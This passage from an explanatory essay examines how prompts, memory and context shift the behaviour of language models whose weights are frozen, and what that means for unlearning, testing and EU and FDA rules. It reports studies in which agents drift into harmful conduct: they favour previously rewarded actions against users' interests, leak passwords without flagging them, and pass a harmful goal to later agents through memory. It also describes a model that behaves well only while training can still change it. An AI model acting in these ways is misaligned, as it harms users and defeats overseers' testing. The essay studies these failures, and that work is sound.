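In the last row, the prompt told the agent to treat its memories as reference material and decide independently, which recovered only about a quarter of the lost refusals. The experiment compared memory with no memory, not with equally long unrelated text, so it doesn't show whether the strategies themselves weakened the refusals or whether any long text about coding would have.

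Shao and colleagues also gave seven models records of past actions and the feedback on them, in 40 made-up cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In more than 60% of cases, models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose what had earned good feedback before, even though it went against the interests of the user or the business. In one case, a medical assistant suggested deep breathing to a user who had been shot. Without the records, no model did anything unsafe. Because the researchers wrote the records themselves, these rates don't measure how often such misleading histories arise.

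In a longer simulation, a customer-service agent handled 100 rounds of conversation and answered ten test questions after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly got much worse. According to the logs, the agent had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it. By contrast, when Shao and colleagues updated the weights of two smaller Qwen models by training them on tasks the models had generated, safety declined gradually over 200 steps. The comparison is loose because the tasks and models differed, but a single memorable entry in a context can plausibly shift behaviour faster than a single small training step.

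Such drift is hard to measure because the agent's tasks also change over time. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email assistant on an Enron employee's mailbox from before the company collapsed. Violations accumulated whether or not the assistant had memory.

They therefore kept the test questions fixed and changed only the memory. For each test, they reset an office assistant, replayed the first part of its history, and asked it the same 40 harmless questions without saving the answers. They repeated this after every 200 interactions for eight memory designs, and also ran each question without memory. They counted a violation only if the answer without memory was safe and the unsafe content came from the memory. A typical violation would be using one patient's records in a reply to another.

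The rates generally rose as the history grew. On the two synthetic histories, a medical practice and a university registrar, designs that searched far back reached about 30 to 50%, while a design that kept only recent entries stayed flat, often between 10 and 20%. Shuffling the history preserved the upward trend for most designs, so the amount of stored content mattered more than its order.

These rates overstate the risk in ordinary use. The researchers chose questions on which at least one design had failed in a pilot run, and randomly chosen questions gave the same trend at lower rates. The measure also does not account for violations that memory prevents. Many of the violations were leaks, and an agent without memory has nothing to leak, so part of the rise reflects the additional information available rather than a change in how the model treats it.

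A second experiment in the same paper comes closer to testing for a change in behavior. Al-Tawaha and colleagues gave agents on OpenClaw and a similar platform 20 developer tasks. For each task, the memory contained the agent's own note describing a routine that would expose passwords. The researchers kept the note the same and added 0, 5,000, 10,000 or 20,000 tokens of harmless developer conversations around it.

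The tests covered four models, from Claude Haiku 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, in seven combinations of model and platform. In every combination the agents exposed passwords more often as the harmless text grew, and no agent ever pointed out the problem. The exposure rate rose fastest for Haiku and slowest for Opus. GPT-5.4 reached 10% (two of 20 tasks) on OpenClaw and 30% (six of 20) on the other platform.

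Al-Tawaha and colleagues suggest that safety instructions lose influence as the context gets longer, and that routine talk about configurations makes exposed passwords seem normal. The first explanation is consistent with the softmax calculation for a 100-token instruction in a long conversation, but the experiment didn't measure attention. Either way, a test with an empty memory would have missed the effect.

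Memory can also mislead a model about facts. In *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026), the smallest of four models, with 0.6 billion parameters, lost 18 points of accuracy because it sometimes followed an outdated note instead of a reliable tool. The largest, with eight billion, ignored the note in the basic test but followed it every time in a harder version. Agents can damage their own notes too. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), four models managed their memory freely. Their accuracy rose at first, then fell as they kept rewriting the memory. After 400 steps, GLM 5.2 was only as accurate as it had been without memory, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was less accurate than it had been without memory.

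### Converting a context into weights

A developer may want the effect of a prompt without having to supply it each time. Context distillation trains a copy of the model to behave without the prompt as the original does with it. If $p_\theta$ is the original model, $C$ the context, and $\theta'$ the weights of the copy, training minimises

$$\sum_x \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid C, x)\,\big\|\,p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

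over a set of example inputs $x$. The KL divergence measures how far two probability distributions are apart, and it is zero when they are equal.

For example, suppose the original gives the word "yes" a probability of 0.9 with the prompt, while the copy gives it 0.5 without the prompt. The gradient at the copy's output for "yes" is then $0.5 - 0.9 = -0.4$. Fine-tuning on a written answer of "yes" would use a target probability of 1, so the gradient would be $0.5 - 1 = -0.5$. Distillation can therefore pass on the prompted model's uncertainty, which a single written answer cannot convey.

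The static patches of Mazzawi and colleagues serve the same purpose as distillation, but they use least squares to match the vectors inside each block. Distillation matches only the final probabilities, and gradient descent determines which weights change. Both methods need example inputs that cover the ways people will use the model.

Distillation takes a training run for every prompt. An adapter generator moves that cost to an earlier stage. It is a second network that takes in a document and outputs a low-rank weight change for the main model, usually as two thin matrices $B$ and $A$:

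$$W' = W + BA .$$

Developers train a generator to turn a document into an adapter, so that the main model with the adapter answers questions as if the document were in its context. After training on many documents, the generator needs only one pass to produce an adapter for a new one. The approach resembles the fast-weight networks of the early 1990s, except that the generator runs once per document and an operator can save the adapter as a file.

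### Undoing a change

| What the system keeps | Where | Who can read it | What removing it restores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast weights | Working memory of the machine that runs the model | The operator, as numbers | The starting values of the fast weights |
| KV cache | Working memory, or a saved copy | The operator, as numbers | The model without that context, unless the text enters again |
| Notes, files and retrieved documents | Files or a database outside the model | Anyone with access, as text | The model without that text, if no copies remain |
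| Separate adapter | Its own weight file | Anyone with the file, as numbers | The original weights |
| Distilled or merged change | The model's own weights | Anyone with the weights, as numbers | There is nothing separate to remove, so this takes a copy of the earlier weights |

Notes are the easiest to inspect, but deleting one may not remove its effect. In an example from Al-Tawaha and colleagues, a system summarised two authorised emails about severance pay, one for £15,000 and one for £25,000, as a range for European staff. The agent then promised a third employee £20,000. Deleting both emails would leave the summary in place. Das and colleagues found that an agent prompted to hold a harmful goal could pass it through memory to a later agent that had not been given that prompt. They also found that removing the memory tool reduced this but did not end it, because agents used ordinary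 files instead.

Removing one passage from a model's running state is also harder than resetting everything. In the delta-rule example, subtracting the first token's contribution leaves

$$\begin{pmatrix}-0.5&-0.5\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad\text{but the second token alone would have written}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The second token's correction depended on what the first had stored. A KV cache has a similar problem above the first block, where later tokens' keys and values already reflect the earlier passage. The reliable way to remove the passage is to restore the state from before it and reprocess the text that followed.

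Rounding can make even a known weight change irreversible. In bfloat16, adding 1 to a weight of 0.01 gives 1.0078, and subtracting 1 again leaves 0.0078 instead of 0.01. An operator who merges an adapter into a model should therefore keep the original weights file, even if the adapter is still available.

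## Safety claims that rest on frozen weights, tested one by one

Anyone who has a model's weight file can check that it is the version the developer tested by comparing its checksum, a short code that almost certainly changes if any part of the file does, with the developer's. Several stronger claims tend to rest on this check: the model will behave as it did in testing, it has stopped learning, a new session returns it to a known state, knowledge removed from the weights is gone, and a fixed network can't be an optimiser. The verdicts on these claims are inferences from the two equivalences and the experiments on context, except where they are attributed to a named source.

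### The tested file and the tested behaviour

The equivalence doesn't affect the narrowest claim, that the weights in use are the ones the developer tested. The patched matrix $W+\Delta W$ describes the prompt's effect mathematically, but the stored weights don't change, so a checksum of them taken during a conversation matches one taken before it.

Users of a hosted service can't run this check, though, and the provider may be serving them different weights. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank paper on how EU law treats AI systems that change, describes comparison tests in which providers randomly send some users to an updated model. It also describes a vendor replacing the general-purpose model inside a recruitment product with a newer version. In such cases the claim is false because the model itself was changed, which has nothing to do with prompts.

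People usually care more about behaviour, and expect users to get what the developer saw in testing. The EU's AI Act relies on a version of this expectation. A high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, it needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". An unmodified system can keep its old assessment, which makes sense only if it still behaves much as it did when it was assessed.

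A component can fail this expectation even if it hasn't changed. In one of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses AI systems from several vendors. System A estimates how risky an operation is for a patient. System C monitors patients on the ward afterwards and sets its alarm threshold according to A's estimate. A's vendor then recalibrates A on newer data, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. C hasn't changed, but its inputs now differ from those it was validated on, so it may perform worse.

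A language model is in the same position whenever its context changes. The claim therefore needs rewording: under the same conditions, the model behaves as it did in testing when given a context the testers tried, and probably when given a similar one.

The second half of that sentence is worth a good deal. Testers don't have to try every prompt if they can sample from the prompts that users send. Suppose they run $n$ sampled prompts and see no failure. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean result is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

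$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If 3,000 test results contain no failures, the failure rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence, whatever happens inside the network. But this rate is an average over the prompts the testers sampled from, and a service with ten million conversations a day could have up to 10,000 failures a day. The bound also no longer holds when the prompts change, for example because the operator adds a memory or an attacker picks prompts that are likely to fail.

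### Learning after release and resetting the session

"The model does not learn after release" is true if learning means changing the trained weights, which freezing prevents, but false if it includes in-context learning, such as GPT-5's improvement on altered arithmetic. Researchers use the word both ways. Dherin and colleagues use the broader sense when they describe models as able to learn new patterns "without any additional weight update".

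Testers can put examples in their prompts and measure how the model learns from them, but this supports the claim only for the kinds of examples they tried. A more accurate claim would be that the saved weights don't change after release, but the model can learn tasks from its context and retains what it learns for as long as the context lasts. If the model has test-time-training layers, the claim also has to include the fact that some of the numbers the model runs on change during use.

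The claim that ending the session restores the tested state is true for a bare model with no stored state, but often false for a product. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) counts three things as knowledge available to a model: what is in its context, what is in its parameters, and what it can retrieve. Ending a session clears only the context.

A new session in a product also rarely starts with an empty context, because the system prompt, tool descriptions and the user's saved notes are usually in place before the first message. If the developer tested the model only with an empty context, ending the session returns it to a state that nobody tested. The password leaks in Al-Tawaha and colleagues' experiment show why this matters.

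An operator can still make the claim true by saving the memory, tools and prompts at the time of testing and restoring them along with the weights. The claim then covers the whole system, so verifying it requires checking the memory, tools and prompts as well as the weights.

### Knowledge removed from the weights

Developers sometimes try to make a model forget part of its training data, which researchers call unlearning. Shumailov and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe its promise for safety, which is that nobody can use a model for a dangerous purpose if the model lacks the capability.

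Unlearning methods differ in how much they remove from a model. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) distinguishes removal, which aims to eliminate the data's influence on the model's parameters, from suppression, which targets the model's outputs. *Position* (2026), a paper on overuse of the term "machine unlearning", reserves the term for methods that aim to match a model retrained without the data. It excludes filters and other interventions at the time of use because the old behaviour can return if someone bypasses them.

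Like a filter, a system prompt that forbids a topic suppresses the model's knowledge of it without removing that knowledge. For any single token, the prompt has the same effect as a change to the weights, but the effect lasts only while the instruction is in the context.

Shumailov and colleagues argue that even perfect removal isn't enough. Suppose a model knows that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big striped cat, and that a zebra is a big striped animal that gallops. The developer removes "tiger" perfectly. A user can then describe a big striped cat in the prompt, and the model can reason about tigers again, because it still has all the parts. The developer can't remove "big" and "striped" as well without damaging what the model knows about zebras. In their notation, if $M$ is the original model, $\hat M$ the one after unlearning and $\hat X$ the removed material, then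 for a suitable prompt

$$M(\hat X) \approx \hat M(\text{prompt} + \hat X).$$

They call this ununlearning. It also applies to a model that never saw the material, so no improvement in unlearning methods can prevent it.

The argument is conceptual, and Shumailov and colleagues report no experiments. Its strength depends on how much the user has to supply. Someone who pastes in a complete dangerous document already has it, and gains only the model's help in understanding and applying it. The argument is more worrying when the model can work out the rest from a short description, and how often that happens is an empirical question.

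Experiments show that models often can't use removed knowledge even when the prompt contains it. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (Peng, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) applied six unlearning methods to two small models, Gemma-2B-IT and Qwen3-8B. The models had learned profiles of made-up authors and were then made to unlearn some of them. The researchers asked about the removed profiles with and without the answer in the prompt. With the answer supplied, the Gemma model's accuracy was 15.5% to 100% lower than before unlearning, and three methods reduced it almost to zero. In one example, the prompt stated how an author worked his native Kuwait into his French writing. When asked about this after unlearning with one of the methods, the model repeated a meaningless syllable.

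*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) reports a similar failure. The researchers used gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training on the unwanted material, to make the model Yi-6B forget part of its data. Its score on that material fell from 78.9 to zero. Putting five examples from the removed set in the prompt raised the score only to 0.01.

These results don't refute Shumailov and colleagues. The examples from the removed set are not the answer to the question, so the Yi-6B test measures whether a few reminders can bring back stored knowledge. Gradient ascent was also one of the methods that left Peng and colleagues' Gemma model unable to use supplied facts, so the failure may reflect damage to the model as much as missing knowledge.

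The token-patch condition suggests when context can undo a weight change. Take the layer from the running example, which turns $(1, 1)$ into $(1, 2)$, and let the second output stand for the unwanted knowledge. Here are two ways to weaken it:

$$W_A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_B=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Without context, $W_A$ gives $(1, 0.5)$ and $W_B$ gives $(1, 0)$. If a prompt shifts the input by $(0, 3)$ to $(1, 4)$, $W_A$ gives $(1, 2)$, the original output. With $W_B$, no prompt can change the second output, because $W_B$ multiplies the only input that fed it by zero. But $W_B$ also blocks prompts that supply the knowledge for a legitimate purpose. A real network has many layers, and the information may take another route, so this is an illustration and not a model of any particular unlearning method.

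Peng and colleagues wanted to keep the legitimate use. They were thinking of copyrighted chapters or personal records, which a developer may have to remove but a user may still paste in. They added a third term to the usual objective, so that training minimises

$$-\lambda_f\,L_f + \lambda_r\,L_r + \lambda_c\,K .$$

$L_f$ is the loss on the material to forget, which training pushes up, and $L_r$ is the loss on the rest, which training keeps down. The new term $K$ is the KL divergence between the original model's answers and the unlearned model's answers when the prompt contains the removed text. The $\lambda$s set how much each term counts. Averaged over three methods, the quality of answers with the text in the prompt rose from 0.54 to 0.98 on the Gemma model and from 0.62 to 0.97 on the Qwen model, on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores without the text changed by about two or three percentage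 points.

So a model can fail to recall a fact and still use it almost perfectly when someone supplies it. A developer can train a model to block recall alone or to block both abilities, and for dangerous knowledge the aim would be to block both. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes models trained on data from which hazardous biology had been filtered out. Some versions also received circuit breaking, a form of safety training that disrupts the model's processing of harmful content. According to the notes on the released models, a version with both safeguards is better at resisting attacks through the context, which suggests that filtering alone had left room for improvement.

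Saying that removed knowledge is gone therefore makes two claims that need separate evidence: that the model no longer supplies the knowledge itself, and that it can't use the knowledge when the context supplies it. The same distinction applies to tendencies, because harmful examples in a prompt can bring back behaviour that safety training had made rare.

Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers will need to filter the model's inputs and outputs. They expect filters to have limits too, because whether a request is harmful can depend on context that the filter doesn't see. They also warn that refusals leak information. If a model refuses to explain how to make a particular chemical, a malicious user learns that the recipe may be worth finding.

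### Tools and optimisers

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler argued that advanced AI could consist of many services, each built for a bounded task, instead of a single agent with its own goals. He distinguished the process that improves a system from the system's competence at its task. A cruder version of this idea is that a network with fixed weights is a tool and therefore can't be an optimiser, but Drexler's argument doesn't need that claim.

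This claim can be tested against the definition of an optimiser in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). A system is an optimiser if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. The definition doesn't require the system's parameters to change. A chess program, for example, searches through huge numbers of positions before each move without changing its program file.

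If training produces a network that searches in this way, freezing the weights preserves the search. Hubinger and colleagues also describe a model whose aims differ from its developers' and which behaves well only while training can still modify it. The danger from such a model would start when training ends, so frozen weights would give no assurance of safety. Neither equivalence helps to answer whether real training produces such models.

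The regression networks of von Oswald and colleagues are a small example of frozen weights that carry out optimisation. It's debatable whether they meet Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimiser, because they compute the gradient of an objective without comparing alternatives. A layer that fits a linear rule to ten examples also has no aims about anything outside its prompt. The token-patch theorem can't settle the question for larger models, because the "gradient steps" it describes also occur in untrained networks.

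The claim about tools doesn't depend on whether the weights are frozen. Drexler's picture is supported by the design of the service: a bounded task, limited resources and limited information carried from one task to the next. An operator can keep these limits even if the weights change. Giving a frozen model a long-term memory, a set of tools and an open-ended goal can remove them.

### The deflationary view

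A sceptic can fairly ask whether the equivalence was needed for any of this. Write $F(\theta, C, x)$ for the output of a model with weights $\theta$ on token $x$ in context $C$. Using $\theta$ for everything a patch may alter, including biases and scales, the theorem states that

$$F(\theta, C, x) = F(\theta + \Delta(C,x),\,\varnothing,\, x),$$

where $\varnothing$ is the empty context. The left-hand side is how people have always described a frozen model. The right-hand side adds no outputs to it. If some prompt acts like an alarming weight edit, a tester who tries that prompt sees the alarming output without computing any patches. Dherin and colleagues themselves call the context vector "an analytical device" for measuring the effect of a piece of context, and note that the model doesn't compute it in a single run.

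The sceptic is right about behaviour, because the theorem shows no new way for a model to go wrong. "Implicit weight updates" is another description of what jailbreaks and poisoned memories do, so it doesn't belong beside them on a list of hazards.

Rewriting a prompt as a weight update shows why we can't infer from unchanged weights that a model's behaviour hasn't changed much. Suppose a developer would want to re-test a model after someone edited the first matrix of every MLP. If a prompt has exactly the same effect on a token as that edit, the unchanged weight file is no reason to skip the test. A test result applies to a particular set of weights and contexts, and it can go out of date when either changes.

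A sceptic can reply that careful testers already knew this. For them the equivalence is only a vivid restatement, and how useful it is depends on how many people make the mistake.

The comparison with a weight edit is also limited, because an edit to the shared weights affects every user and every later token, while one user's prompt affects one conversation. Demanding a new safety assessment for each message would be absurd. The argument for reassessment is much stronger for contexts that many conversations share, such as a system prompt, a tool description or a common memory, which also stay in place long enough to be tested.

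### Do deployed models retrain themselves?

The opposite mistake is to conclude that every deployed model retrains itself whenever someone uses it. Some of the researchers' wording makes this mistake easy to make. Goldwaser and colleagues ask how a static network can "reprogram" itself (the quotation marks are theirs), and Dherin and colleagues write of "implicit low-rank finetuning".

Retraining computes new weights, stores them and then uses them on other inputs, but an ordinary transformer does none of this with the token-patch.

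The equivalent weight change is also not unique. Goldwaser and colleagues chose rank-one updates spread over all the layers, partly because these are small and easier to interpret. A log of the weight change caused by a prompt would therefore depend on such choices as well as on the model.

The claim is closer to true for models with fast weights, which do compute weight updates as they read, but their saved file stays the same. A developer who fine-tunes a model on its users' conversations does retrain it, but does so deliberately and produces a new file.

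### Modified systems under EU law

If a test covers a set of contexts, someone has to decide when a new context calls for a new test. The EU's AI Act has the most developed rules on this, which apply to high-risk systems. Their start has moved to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as employment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain EU legislation, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act* summary. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July. The Commission's online text of Article 43 does not yet include the amendments, so the article's wording may have changed.

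The European Commission's *Article 3* page and CERRE define a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. The definition doesn't mention weights. In one of CERRE's examples, an HR department uses the vendor's settings page to adjust how a recruitment system scores candidates and to lower the cut-off for its shortlist. These adjustments may change the system's risks even though the code and training data stay the same.

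A new system prompt could therefore be a substantial modification. CERRE proposes that the Commission's guidelines list the kinds of change that may alter a system's risks, including added tools, new data sources and "revised system prompts that unlock new capabilities". As of June 2026, the Commission had not published the guidelines. Companies such as Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input to CERRE's series, and they have an interest in which changes count as substantial.

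Providers can partly determine what counts as a substantial modification, because a change they planned for in the first assessment does not count as one. For instance, they could have the system assessed for a stated range of system prompts and then switch freely between them. This would give legal form to the idea that a test covers a set of contexts.

A prompt can also bring a system under the high-risk rules for the first time. CERRE describes a company that builds a recruitment tool on a general-purpose model. The company sends the model CVs and a job description in a prompt template and gets back a ranked shortlist. It becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties of that role, even though it has not changed the weights. The new purpose triggers the rules, and the company pursues that purpose largely through the template.

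General-purpose assistants are harder to deal with because they have no initial assessment to compare changes against. If personnel staff use an office assistant to summarise CVs, it is unclear whether their employer has become a high-risk provider. It is also unclear who is responsible when an agent with tools takes up a high-risk task that nobody assigned to it. CERRE considers the existing provision poorly suited to such cases. The Commission's draft classification guidelines partly address them by treating linked AI systems and agents that serve one high-risk purpose as a single system, according to Mondaq.

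### Systems that "continue to learn"

Under the Act, when a high-risk system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented don't count as substantial modifications. Whether this rule covers an agent with frozen weights and a growing memory depends on what "learn" means. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page explains it as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which describes behaviour and doesn't refer to weights. An agent that writes down strategies and follows them the next week fits this description well.

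The opposite reading is also possible, because the recital concerns changes "to the algorithm and the performance" of a system, and one could argue that a saved note is data that leaves the algorithm unchanged. The Act's general definition of an AI system doesn't settle the question. According to the *Definitions* page of the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator, an AI system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", so the definition covers systems that adapt and systems that don't.

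Article 15(4), in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires developers of systems that continue to learn to limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the input for later operations. The highly rated refund in Shao and colleagues' customer-service simulation is an example of such a loop, though the agent's weights never changed. If "learning" means changing weights, the duty would not cover such an agent, even though the loop runs through its inputs as the article describes. Reading "learning" as a change in behaviour fits the purpose of the rule better, but no court or regulator is known to have adopted that reading.

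### Medical devices and developers' own rules

*Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software as a Medical Device* (US Food and Drug Administration, 2019) distinguished locked from adaptive algorithms. A locked algorithm gives the same result each time for the same input and doesn't change with use, while an adaptive one changes its behaviour through a defined learning process.

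Whether a language model with a memory is locked depends on what counts as the input. Suppose a doctor asks the same question in March and in June, and the answer differs because the system saved notes in between. If the notes are part of the input, the input has changed and the algorithm is still locked. If the input is only what the doctor typed, the algorithm has changed with use, even though its weights have not. The second reading is closer to what a doctor would want to know.

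The FDA's later guidance on predetermined change control plans (2024) relies less on this distinction. A manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will validate them and what effects it expects. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. Other changes to a marketed device usually need a new submission if they could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness, and a new system prompt could do that as easily as new weights.

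Developers of general-purpose models set their own triggers for new safety assessments. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (October 2024) called for a full assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed. Signs of this included four times as much effective computing power in training, or six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and other methods of drawing out capabilities, which can include better prompts and tools around unchanged weights. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also covered significant changes in how an existing model is deployed, such as major new features, if earlier safety reports no longer reasonably applied as a result.

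The following readings of these texts are inferences, and no regulator or company has confirmed them:

| Rule | New system prompt | Memory that grows in use | New tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for an assessed high-risk system | Counts if unplanned and it affects compliance or purpose | Adding it counts on the same terms; growth may be exempt if planned as "learning" | Counts on the same terms as a prompt |
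| FDA, for a marketed device | Counts if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness and no plan covers it | Adding it counts on the same terms; growth is unclear | Counts on the same terms as a prompt |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Not alone, but better prompting counts towards the six months | Not alone, but may count in the same way | Not alone, but may count in the same way |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Counts if significant enough to make the earlier reports inapplicable | Adding it may count as a major feature; growth probably doesn't | May count as a major feature |

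These rules can all apply even if nobody has changed the weights. The memory column is the difficult one, because most of the triggers are events such as an update, a new feature or a new purpose. A memory grows a little with each use, and no single entry looks like a modification. To catch a sudden decline like the one in Shao and colleagues' simulation, an operator would have to re-test the system with its current memory at regular intervals, even if nobody has decided to change anything.
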